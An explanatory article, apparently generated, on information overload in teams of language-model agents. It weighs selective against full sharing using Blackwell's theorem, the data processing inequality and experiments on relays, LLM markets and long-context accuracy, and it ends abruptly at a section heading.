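# Information overload in teams of language-model agents, and when selective sharing beats telling every agent everything

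## Agent teams, shared information and the overload argument

Information overload in a team of language-model agents is a drop in performance caused by giving the agents material they do not need. Many teams use a common transcript or memory that every agent reads in full, so that no agent misses anything. Others give each agent only a selected part of what the team knows. The argument for selective sharing is that agents misuse information they do not need, or lose track of what they do need, so a team can do better when it chooses what to share with each agent.

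### What an agent reads

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that acts in steps towards a goal, often with tools such as web search, and can read and send messages. At each step it works from its context, which is all the text it has at that moment, including its instructions, the user's request, earlier messages and the results its tools returned. The context window is the maximum length of that text. An agent "knows" what a teammate found if the finding is in its context or the agent can fetch it, and otherwise the agent cannot use it.

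Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, put this into symbols. Leaving out the time step, what agent *i* has to go on is

$$o_i = O_i(s, h_i, Q).$$

Here $s$ is the state of the environment (files, web pages and so on), $Q$ is the task, and $h_i$ is the part of the team's history that agent *i* can see. Under full sharing, $h_i$ is the whole history for every agent, while under selective sharing each agent gets its own extract or summary.

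Suppose three agents are writing a report on whether a city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. A planner splits the job into questions, a searcher opens web pages, and a writer drafts the text. Say the searcher opens thirty pages totaling 60,000 tokens, and everything the report needs from them would fit in about 1,500. That proportion is realistic, since Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes helper agents that read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

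| Agent | Sees under full sharing | Sees under selective sharing |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Planner | The request, its outline, all thirty pages, every draft | The request, its outline, a short notice as each part is finished |
| Searcher | The request, the outline, all thirty pages, every draft | The question it has to answer and the pages it opens |
| Writer | The request, the outline, all thirty pages, every draft | The outline, the searcher's 1,500-token note, its own drafts |

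Suppose one manufacturer's page gives a range of 300 kilometres, and a footnote adds that the figure holds only in mild weather. Under full sharing, the writer has the footnote, somewhere among 60,000 tokens on ticket prices and depot leases. Under selective sharing, the writer has it only if the searcher included it in the note. If the searcher left it out, the result is relay loss, which means that a message omitted something the receiver needed.

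### Broadcasts, shared memories and relays

The simplest way for agents to share information is to broadcast it. Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation describes a group chat in which an orchestrator sends each agent's reply to all the others, so every agent has the complete conversation before its next turn. *Group Chat*, a guide to the same pattern in Microsoft's AutoGen library, describes a writer, an illustrator and an editor all posting to one thread.

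Agents with a shared memory leave information in a common store and look it up later. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025), a survey of how designers manage what models read, describes such stores, including the "blackboard", which designers divide by topic or task so that each agent monitors only the segments relevant to its expertise. The bus team could keep its thirty pages in such a store. Whether that counts as full sharing depends on whether the writer reads all thirty pages or only looks up the section on range.

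A relay, such as the searcher's note, is the message one agent passes to the next in place of its whole context. Many systems skip the relay and pass on everything. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, for example, an agent that takes over a conversation sees all of it unless the developer adds a filter, according to the documentation page *Handoffs*. Inspect, the testing tool of the UK's AI Security Institute, also passes on everything by default except each agent's standing instructions. UK AISI's *Multi Agent* explains that Inspect removes these at the handoff because they easily confuse other agents.

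Other products start from the opposite default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a guide to running several coding agents together, describes teams in which each agent has its own context window. Each teammate starts with the project's files and settings and a prompt from the lead agent, but not the lead's conversation history. Messages go to a named recipient, so an agent must send a separate message to each of the others to reach them all. However, the teammates all share a task list.

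### Where the argument comes from

The economist Herbert Simon made the overload argument in 1971, when he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because reading uses up the reader's attention. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reprints the passage and his design rule that a new unit lightens the load on the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. The searcher easily meets this condition, since it takes in 60,000 tokens and gives out 1,500.

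Jiang and Lu (2018) made a version of the overload argument in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*. They argued that an agent in a large group cannot tell valuable messages from the rest, so sharing everything with everyone barely helps and can even impair cooperation. Their argument concerned reinforcement-learning agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. These agents exchange lists of numbers rather than language.

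In Jiang and Lu's first test, 50 agents had to spread out over 50 landmarks without colliding. Two of the systems they compared shared information among all the agents. CommNet gave each agent an average of the others' messages, and BiCNet combined the messages with a recurrent network, which works roughly like a weighted average. In a third system, DDPG, the agents exchanged nothing. In Jiang and Lu's own system, ATOC, each agent decided every 15 steps whether to communicate, and did so only with a few nearby agents. In a second test, 50 agents had to push a heavy ball to a target.

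| System | Landmarks occupied | Ball-pushing score (0 to 1) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Selective communication (ATOC) | 92% | 0.95 |
| ATOC with messages switched off after training | 40% | 0.86 |
| No communication (DDPG) | 22% | 0.50 |
| Full communication (CommNet) | 12% | 0.71 |
| Full communication (BiCNet) | 16% | 0.77 |

In the landmark task, the agents that heard everything did worse than the agents that heard nothing. Jiang and Lu attribute this to averaging, which gives a distant agent the same weight as a neighbour heading for the same landmark. In the ball-pushing task, however, agents with full communication did much better than silent ones. The ball-pushers shared one reward, whereas each agent in the landmark task collected its own, so some of the harm there may come from rivalry over landmarks. ATOC beat both full-communication systems on both tasks even with its messages switched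 off, so part of its lead must come from how it was trained rather than how much it shared. The study is a precursor to the overload argument for language models, but it is weak evidence for that argument.

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) brought the claim to language models in *MetaGPT*, which simulates a software company. Agents acting as a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester publish documents to a common pool of messages. "Sharing all information with every agent can lead to information overload", the researchers wrote, so they had each role subscribe to the documents that concern it. On a four-point scale for whether the finished software ran, MetaGPT scored 3.75, against 2.25 for ChatDev, whose agents work through dialogue. But MetaGPT also differed from ChatDev in its structured documents and in running and debugging its own code. An ablation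 study tested the contributions of the roles and the debugging step by removing them. Neither comparison changed how much each agent read, so the overload claim was a plausible reason for the design, but the study did not measure it.

According to Hu and colleagues, the first teams of language-model agents kept separate memories and exchanged messages, which led to duplicated work and fragmented context. Designers then introduced shared stores, which helped with both problems, but indiscriminate sharing caused "memory clutter". The argument for selective sharing is partly a reaction to that clutter, though sharing less would probably bring back some of the duplication and fragmentation.

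### The argument in four premises

Put carefully, the case for selective sharing runs as follows.

1. Agents use their context imperfectly. An agent can have a fact in front of it and still fail to act on it.
2. Full sharing adds a good deal of material to each agent's context, much of which that agent does not need.
3. The added material costs the agent more accuracy than the useful part of it adds.
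4. Someone, or some program, can pick out the useful part beforehand at acceptable cost.

If all four hold, the team should share selectively. They do not carry equal weight, though, and a little arithmetic brings out how the last two depend on each other. Let *g* be the accuracy an agent gains from the useful part of the added material, and *c* the accuracy it loses from having to read the rest. Suppose a selective policy delivers a fraction *r* of the useful gain, lets nothing useless through, and costs *k* to run, measured in the same units. Treating gains and losses as if they simply add up, selective sharing beats full sharing when

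$$c > (1 - r)\,g + k.$$

The left side is the harm the team avoids, and the right side is relay loss plus the overhead of choosing. If selection is perfect and adds no overhead (*r* = 1, *k* = 0), any harm from the surplus satisfies the condition, so premise 3 is stronger than the argument needs. If selection is so bad that nothing useful gets through (*r* = 0), the condition becomes *c* > *g*, which is exactly premise 3. That is the situation in the landmark test, where hearing everything was worse than hearing nothing.

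Most real cases presumably lie in between. In an invented example based on the bus report, the writer gets 60% of the claims right without the searcher's pages, the useful part of those pages would add 20 points, and reading the rest lowers accuracy by 8 points. Full sharing then gives 72%. A note that preserves nine tenths of the useful gain gives 78%, and one that preserves half gives 70%. Premise 3 is false here, since 8 is less than 20, but selective sharing still beats full sharing with the first note, though not with the second.

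Premise 1 has decent support. Anthropic reports that models recall what is in a context less accurately as it gets longer, and that every model shows this gradual decline to some degree. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) argues that, in a team, the receiving agent might not reach a correct answer even if another agent could pass on everything it had observed. But the premise holds only to a degree, which changes as models improve. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) compared single agents that keep all their reasoning in one context with teams whose members have separate contexts joined by short relays. Where the relays lost information, the teams' advantage shrank or reversed, especially for stronger models, which can already find what they need in a cluttered context and so gain little from a tidier one.

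Premise 2 is easier to accept for the bus team than for some other teams. In Microsoft's group chat example, a writer and a reviewer pass one slogan back and forth. Nearly every message is relevant to both agents' next step, so there is little to remove.

Premise 4 seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Whoever selects the information has to judge what another agent will need before that agent has started work, and the searcher may not know that the writer will compare winter timetables. Anthropic similarly warns that overly aggressive compression in summaries can drop details whose importance only becomes apparent later. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the dilemma of a main agent briefing another agent on a task. If the main agent hands over its full context, the receiver has to work out again what is relevant, on a limited budget. A short message can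 name the target directly, but it may leave out something useful or put it in a form the receiver cannot easily use. Across six benchmarks, including software repair and customer service, messages helped when the context the receiver could already see lacked useful information. When that context was already informative, the effect varied with how the receiver took in the message.

### What counts as overload

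Information overload is a fall in performance caused by the volume or irrelevance of added material that an ideal reader could have ignored without doing worse. An ideal reader is an imagined agent that draws every correct inference from its context without effort. This definition is stricter and more useful than the loose usage in writing on agent teams, where "overload" sometimes means any case in which more communication accompanied worse results.

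To test for overload in the bus team, one would give the writer a good note that includes the footnote, then give the same writer the same note plus the thirty pages, and compare the drafts. An ideal reader would do equally well both times, so if the second draft is worse, the writer was overloaded. If the second draft is just as good but cost forty times as much to produce, the team has wasted money, but the writer was not overloaded. A single agent can also be overloaded. *Context Engineering 2.0* uses "context overload" to describe an agent swamped by its own memory.

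Copied errors are a different problem from overload. Suppose the searcher misreads the range as 500 kilometres and the writer repeats it. An ideal reader with the source page would have ignored the mistake, as the definition of overload requires, but the cause doesn't fit the definition because the harm came from what a single short line claimed. One way to tell the two problems apart is to replace the wrong line with a true but unneeded one of the same length and on the same topic. If the draft recovers, the problem was the error. How far such an error spreads depends on the team's communication graph, which shows which agents read which others. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes harm that is easy to mistake for overload. When every agent already had all the evidence, three established ways of organising a team did no better than a plain majority vote that used the same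 amount of computation. Messages mostly repeated what their readers already knew, and confident agents outvoted the one that was right.

So far the planner, the searcher and the writer have all wanted a good report, but sharing everything can also do harm when agents' aims conflict. Suppose two writers from rival departments bid for the searcher's time, and each can see what the other is willing to pay. They may bid in ways that leave both worse off, even if each reads everything correctly. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) put language-model agents into auctions and trading games roughly like this and varied how much they knew about one another's preferences, values and costs. In the auctions, full information cut the gains achieved by agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum available. Misreading may have contributed, and the totals alone don't show how much, but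 the result can be explained without it. A rival's costs are relevant to a bidder, so an ideal reader would have used that information too, and shorter messages would not have removed the reason to use it.

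## Why more information cannot hurt an ideal reader but can hurt agents with conflicting aims

The definition of overload relies on an ideal reader, who can ignore surplus material without doing any worse. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell showed that an optimal decision-maker of this kind never does worse, on average, with more information, as long as the information is free. *Who Should Know What?* explains that the decision-maker can always act as it would have without the new information. More information therefore adds possible strategies and removes none, so the best available strategy cannot get worse.

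In symbols, let $Y$ be the fact the decision-maker wants to get right, $M$ what it already has, and $W$ an extra signal. Write $V(\cdot)$ for the smallest expected loss it can achieve with given information. Then

$$V(M, W) \le V(M).$$

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) applies this to agents. It adds that if $W$ contains anything about $Y$ that $M$ lacks, $W$ strictly helps on at least one task.

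### A worked example with sensors

Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being faulty, and each of its sensors is right 70% of the time, independently of the others.

| Readings | Best rule | How often the decision is right |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One | Believe it | 70% |
| Two | Believe them if they agree, otherwise pick either | 49% + half of 42% = 70% |
| Three | Follow the majority | 34.3% + 44.1% = 78.4% |

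The second reading doesn't improve accuracy, because when it contradicts the first, the evidence is evenly balanced. It does help the decision-maker judge how confident to be. When the two readings agree, they are right about 84% of the time, and when they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. If the decision-maker could call an engineer in doubtful cases, this would help them decide when to do so.

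The guarantee holds only on average. When the team goes from one reading to three, the two new readings wrongly outvote a correct first reading 6.3% of the time and rightly outvote a wrong one 14.7% of the time, which accounts for the gain of 8.4 points. Someone who looked only at the team's failures would find many cases in which the extra information had misled it, even though that information improved its accuracy overall.

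If we add two broken sensors that give random readings, an ideal reader who knows they are broken ignores them and stays at 78.4%. A reader that follows the majority of all five readings falls to 72.1%. This is a small example of information overload, and the whole loss comes from giving weight to useless readings. Blackwell's result assumes that the decision-maker knows how reliable each source is, as the ideal reader does here, but agents often have to guess.

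### Extending the result to a team

The same reasoning applies to a team whose members all want the same outcome. If every agent sees more than just its own part, the team can still carry out the best joint plan it had before, and no agent has a reason to leave that plan except for one that is better for everyone. So the best available result can't get worse.

This assumes that the agents act on a joint plan. Suppose two coding agents both see a bug report that previously went to only one of them, and both rewrite the same file. They have the same goal and both understand the report, but the team does worse than before because neither agent allowed for what the other would do. An ideal team would have agreed beforehand on who handles such reports, which would have avoided the harm without hiding the report from either agent.

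### Why a summary cannot beat its source

A related result concerns relays. The data processing inequality states that a summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. Formally, let $C$ be the full context and $M$ a message written from $C$ alone. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where the mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much seeing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, on average.

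Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the inequality to argue that one agent with all the information should do at least as well as a team that passes messages. They connect information to errors by pointing out that an agent with the full context could write the team's messages itself, look only at those, and decide exactly as the team would, with the same error rate. Since this is only one of the strategies open to the agent, its best strategy has an error rate no higher than the team's.

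A summary can omit information without reducing accuracy on the question at hand. If an agent reports only that most of the three sensor readings indicate a fault, the receiver is still right 78.4% of the time. But it can no longer distinguish a unanimous verdict, which is right 93% of the time, from a split one, which is right 70% of the time. The receiver would need that distinction to weigh a fourth reading correctly.

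A summary can be accurate and still lose nearly all the useful information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which connector the warehouse sent. If both types are equally common, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it has seen. Exchanging those estimates doesn't help, but exchanging the connector types lets the agents determine whether the two match. In an experiment with 60 more elaborate orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the specifications to one reader gave all 60. For two of the three models tested, each agent's own probabilities were exactly right, so the whole loss came from sending probabilities instead of specifications.

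Ao and colleagues prove a more general version, which covers almost any arrangement of agents without loops. The agents may start from shared evidence, add results from their own tools, send messages and act partly at random. The team's expected loss is still at least as high as that of one ideal decision-maker who sees all the evidence that entered the system, because nothing the agents do among themselves gives them further information about the answer. Rereading the same evidence or criticising one's own draft therefore cannot improve the best achievable result, but running a test on the code can, because the test result is new evidence.

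Ao and colleagues show that when all the agents start from the same evidence, designing the team amounts to choosing how to compress that evidence for the agent that decides last. They also derive the exact loss from compression for agents that report probabilities. Under the usual scoring rules, this loss is the average gap between the probabilities supported by the full evidence and those supported by the message, though each rule measures the gap differently. With logarithmic scoring, the total loss along a chain of relays is the sum of the losses at each link, and no link can reduce it.

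*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves much the same result and calls it a "sanity check" rather than a recommendation to send everything to one agent. The proof assumes unlimited context. When context is limited, a central agent can take in only so many messages, and a hierarchy may be worth the information it loses. The theorems give the best performance an ideal reader can achieve, which a team can match if its relays pass on everything. How close real agents get depends on how fast their accuracy falls as the context fills up (the context degradation curve).

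### What happens when agents have equal budgets

Teams often beat single agents in published comparisons, but they also tend to do more computation. Tran and Kiela therefore gave teams and single agents the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates while reasoning before it answers. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. In their main team, a planner split the question into steps, workers each took a step in turn and passed the result on, and a final agent wrote the answer. They also tried four other team designs, including a debate in which two agents answered and then criticised each other. The table gives average accuracy over all models and both question sets.

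| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the teams produced useful reasoning. The teams' lead at that budget may come from text they wrote outside the thinking budget, since each member still produced an answer. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. Its lead over debate was small by 10,000 tokens, and it lost some individual comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set, for example, debate scored 47.0% at 5,000 tokens, against 41.9% for the standard single agent.

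With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong. In 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent lost the correct answer in the same way on 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right. So an answer could be lost without message passing, though passing messages probably added opportunities for this.

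These experiments support the claim that splitting up a chain of reasoning has a drawback. They are less informative about teams like the bus team, whose members have different documents to read. The budget was also only a cap, and the single agents often didn't use all of it.

Tran and Kiela then damaged the context to see whether the result would reverse. Using one Qwen model at 1,000 tokens, they deleted words, masked them, replaced them with random ones, or added sentences that were on the same topic but irrelevant to the question. The sequential team overtook the single agent when they masked or replaced 70% of the tokens, but the single agent kept a small edge when they deleted the same share. With added sentences, the single agent stayed ahead throughout, though by less than with clean text.

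Adding sentences was the test closest to overload, and it did not produce the reversal. This is evidence that surplus material alone is not enough to make a team better than a single agent, at least in the amounts tested. The reversals that did occur are compatible with the inequality. If both systems worked from the same damaged text, as the description suggests, an ideal single reader would have done at least as well as the team. The team must then have been better than the actual single agent at extracting information from that text, perhaps because working in steps gave it more chances to discard nonsense.

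Ao and colleagues ran a harsher test on 200 four-option exam questions. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly when one agent saw the question and decided. With plain relays between agents, accuracy fell to 41.2% for two agents, 43.5% for three and 22.5% for five. A chain of three that passed on probabilities instead scored 75.2%, so much of the damage came from the form of the message. The five-agent result is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Lost information alone can't explain this, since a final agent that received nothing could still have guessed. The plain relays must have misled it or left it unable to give a valid answer, so this result is a poor estimate of how much accuracy a sensible relay loses.

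### Where the guarantee stops

Blackwell's result concerns a single decision-maker, and it extends to a team because the members want the same thing. When agents' aims conflict, information can leave all of them worse off even if they understand it perfectly. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this point in the 1970s by distinguishing information's private value from its social value.

Suppose a flood will destroy one of two farmers' harvests, with equal odds, and each harvest is worth 100. Each farmer's satisfaction is the square root of the value they end up with, so both prefer a certain 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. If neither knows where the flood will strike, both will agree to split the surviving harvest, which gives each a satisfaction of about 7.1. Now suppose that before they make the deal, both farmers learn from a perfect forecast whose field will flood. The farmer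 on dry land then has no reason to share, so one farmer's satisfaction is 10 and the other's is 0. Since each farmer is equally likely to be flooded, the satisfaction each could expect before hearing the forecast is only 5.

Either farmer can still ignore the forecast and offer the old deal. But Blackwell's argument requires that ignoring the information bring back the old outcome, and here it doesn't, because the other farmer has seen the forecast too and would now act differently. A farmer who had received the forecast in secret could not have lost by it.

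### Markets run by language models

*Who Should Know What?* tested for this effect in ten models, using three kinds of market. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own gains, and in the main experiments every agent in a market ran on the same model.

- In the trading game, two agents with different stocks of goods exchanged up to eight messages to agree on a swap.
- In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of one item.
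- In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same moment. A program paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, and so on down the list, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

Agents in the trading game and the auction had one of three levels of information. They knew only their own values or costs, they also knew a ranking, or they knew everyone's exact figures. In the trading game, the ranking showed how the other side ordered the goods, and in the auction it showed how the traders ranked against one another. The table compares the total gain agents achieved with rankings and with exact figures, as a percentage of the largest total gain available.

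| Market | Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

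In the auctions, exact figures lowered total gains for nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. With exact figures, sellers on every model asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash offered further below their values. The prices still paired the right buyers and sellers. For both Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, these pairs would have captured more than 99% of the possible gains if every profitable pair had traded, but many did not because their prices were too far apart.

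Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and a seller's cost is 30. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 70 and the seller might ask 40, and they trade. Once both know both figures, the seller may hold out for 70 while the buyer offers only 40, and they lose the gain of 50 from trading. Each has made the mistake of overestimating how far the other will give way, but two agents who wanted the largest total gain would have had no reason to haggle over the price.

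A further experiment supports that reading. The researchers added a mediator to 30 of the trading markets. It was another copy of the same model, told to maximise the total gain, and it proposed a swap that the two traders could accept or refuse. With four models, mediators did best when they had exact figures and came close to the maximum, while traders negotiating directly in the same markets did better with rankings. The two set-ups also differed in their prompts and in how the agents communicated, so the change of aim may not account for all of the difference.

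Exact figures also helped some self-interested agents, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.3 in the trading game. Sonnet 5 and Luna had captured only about 70% of the available gain with rankings, so there were better swaps left to find. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 were already above 97%, and for them the extra detail mostly helped agents claim a larger share. With ten goods instead of two, good swaps were harder to find, and exact figures increased the total gain for nine of ten models. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with exact figures in the two-good game, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

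In six-message bargaining, where the score rewarded both reaching a deal and splitting the gain evenly, full disclosure helped seven models and hurt three. With Grok 4.7, it raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 80% to 100%, but the deals became very lopsided. Disclosure can therefore hurt agents with conflicting aims, but it does not always do so. The outcome depends on whether the agents use the information mainly to find gains or to fight over how to divide them.

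### Ten agents watching one another

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) covers a broader range of games. Ten identical agents played each game for 20 rounds without being able to send messages. By default, each agent saw only its own history and an anonymous report on how the group had done. The researchers varied the number of links that let one agent see another's past moves, from none to all 90 possible. The table gives total welfare, with later rounds weighted slightly less. The scales differ between games, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

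| Game | No links | All 90 links |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Finding out whether an unknown option pays better | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing numbers that must add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Hunting together, which succeeds only if all ten join in | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Paying into a common pool | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Paying into a pool that returns nothing until it reaches a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 |
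| Going to a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't crowded | 192 | 125 |

In the first three games, the choices that attract an individual agent are broadly good for the group, and seeing more either helped or made no clear difference (the trend in the hunting game was not statistically significant). In the other three, agents can gain at the group's expense, and welfare tended to fall as they saw more. Ilami and Heydari attribute this to imitation. Agents moved towards what they saw others doing in five of the six games, and away from it in the bar game.

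The evidence for this pattern is thin. Of the study's 1,080 episodes, 504 varied the number of links, and the rest tested how to arrange the links and when to reveal the moves. All of them used one small model, qwen2.5:7b. The test of whether the two groups of games differ gave p = 0.05, the strongest result possible, because six games can form two groups of three in only 20 ways and even a perfect separation has a one-in-20 chance of arising by luck. The researchers also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until information had room to affect the results.

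The common-pool game is an imperfect example of Hirshleifer's effect for another reason. Each token an agent contributes returns half a token to that agent and five to the group. In the textbook version with a known final round, rational selfish players contribute nothing, however much they see. The high welfare without links therefore depended on the agents being more generous than that theory predicts. When agents could see one another's moves, low contributions spread. The auctions are better evidence that disclosure does harm through the agents' incentives, while the pool game seems to combine incentives with copying.

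Agents with separate interests can also benefit from sharing information. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) simulated a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer, each trying to minimise its own costs. In such chains, small changes in customer demand can cause large swings in orders further up. Sharing information significantly reduced those swings with all three models tested. Sharing between just two neighbouring firms brought benefits comparable to sharing among all four, although the short published account gives no figures for that comparison. Steadier orders presumably suit every firm, so their interests conflicted less than in an auction, where a better price for one side is a worse price for the other.

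### What can go wrong when the aim is shared

If a team really has one aim and its information is free, conflicting incentives cannot explain why full sharing made the team perform worse. Some agent must have read its context imperfectly, or the agents must have used one another's conclusions poorly, including by failing to allow for what a teammate would do. The bus team meets these conditions, as do most teams that write software or answer questions for a single user.

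Examples of imperfect reading are easy to find. When Ao and colleagues let a single agent look things up in Wikipedia, its score on the exam questions fell from 90.7% to 87.2%. An ideal reader would have ignored any page that didn't help. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, an agent received a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compact code and the number of the entry it needed. It got 22 of 25 cases right, and all 25 when given eight times the allowance for reasoning. The table always contained the answer, so the three errors came from the amount of work needed to extract it.

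*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* reports a much larger effect. On a test of finding the right code and the right next action, a small Qwen model succeeded in 63.3% of steps by itself, 77.5% with a short message from a stronger model, and 29.4% with the full context. But sending a limited reader less does not always help. On a test of using software tools, the success rate was 90.3% with the full context, 65.3% with the short message, and 88.9% with neither. The paper also proves that a shorter message can keep everything the receiver needs and still leave a limited reader little better than a coin toss, on a task where the raw context would have produced no errors.

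Misusing other agents' conclusions can do harm even when every agent has read its own material correctly. In the three-sensor example, five agents might report, three on the same sensor and one on each of the others. A team that counts these reports as five votes always follows the sensor with three votes, so it is right 70% of the time. If it recognized those three reports as copies of one reading and counted them once, it would be right 78.4% of the time. Chu and Shen's sensor task had a similar problem, since three agents with private readings had also all seen the same inspection result. A formula that counted the inspection only once gave exactly the right probability in all 32 possible cases.

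## How a fuller context lowers one agent's accuracy

The first premise of the overload argument is that agents use their context imperfectly. Full sharing does harm only if agents also fail more often as their context fills up, so that the context degradation curve rises. If the curve is flat, an agent loses no accuracy by reading the whole team's transcript.

*Context Rot*, a report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber for the database company Chroma, tested 18 models from 2025 and earlier and found them less reliable on longer inputs, even when the task was simple. But a longer input may also contain irrelevant or misleading passages, put the needed fact in a worse position, or include the agent's own earlier errors. It matters to a team whether length or one of these is the problem, because the remedies differ. For example, a badly placed fact can be moved to the end of the context without withholding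 information from any agent.

### Length when the agent finds the passage

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took problems that models can usually solve and inserted filler between the facts and the question. In separate runs, they asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word, to check whether the models could still find them. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy at solving them dropped by 24.2%.

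The filler in that test was essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues therefore tried blank spaces, which usually lowered accuracy less, and then masked the filler so that the model couldn't read it. The table shows accuracy with no filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, masked filler |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
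| Adding three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing code | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Masking removes the distraction but leaves a long gap between the facts and the question, which could itself cause these losses. To rule that out, the researchers put blank spaces before the facts and placed the question directly after the facts. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. This is the clearest evidence that length alone can lower accuracy, though it comes from two small models.

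Larger models mostly held up better. With 30,000 blank spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o still added variables perfectly. On school mathematics, it lost 7 points while Gemini 2.0 gained 6. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on multiple-choice questions. The lower score is worse than guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* that context length had almost no effect on accuracy when a complete mathematics problem came at the end of the context. Nine models, including the small Qwen 2.5-7B, scored between 90% and 100% with roughly 64,000 tokens of other problems and their solutions before the problem, about the same as with 8,000. Length alone therefore lowers accuracy only for some models on some tasks.

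When a long input lowers a model's accuracy, the model can sometimes do better by shortening the input itself. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from that copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The copy added no information, so it would not have helped an ideal reader.

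### Irrelevant and misleading passages

Irrelevant text is often harmless if it looks different from what the agent needs. In one test from *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to find a numeric code among up to 100 distracting sentences. It was always right when the distracting sentences were clearly different from the target sentence or gave codes under another label, such as "backup code". Accuracy fell to between 0% and 7% when the distracting sentences repeated the target sentence with a different number.

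That collapse is weak evidence of overload. With one such decoy among fifty distractors, accuracy was 67%, and with two it was 33%. If nothing else marked the right sentence, even an ideal reader would have had to guess, and would have been right 50% of the time with one decoy and 33% with two. The model's results are close to that, given only 15 trials per condition. The bus team's writer would have the same trouble if two pages gave different ranges for the same bus and nothing showed which was correct.

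Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found that irrelevant text can cause errors that ambiguity cannot explain. A small Qwen model, with its reasoning mode off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record it had to add two numbers, copy a code and write a running count, which meant adding one to the count in its previous answer. It never lost count in 20 runs without extra text, but it lost count in all 20 runs with a block of irrelevant prose before each record. Its error rate on the codes and sums was 0.77% without the prose and 0.58% with it, a difference that chance could explain.

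The added text lengthened the typical prompt at step 100 only from about 5,900 tokens to 6,700. A shorter block listing codes the model had already seen, which was relevant to another part of the task, also made the model lose count in every run. The harm may have come from putting any text, relevant or not, between the model's last count and its next one. In a later experiment with the irrelevant prose, the model made no counting errors when it was given an exact reminder of the count before each record, while 15 of 20 runs without the reminder had at least one.

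*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) partly explains what happens inside a model when its context includes irrelevant text. Attention heads are components that control how much the model draws on each earlier token. The study identified heads whose attention to an irrelevant sentence coincided with weaker direct support for the correct answer. For example, a sentence about computer simulations can compete with the subject of an unrelated question.

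### The position of the needed text

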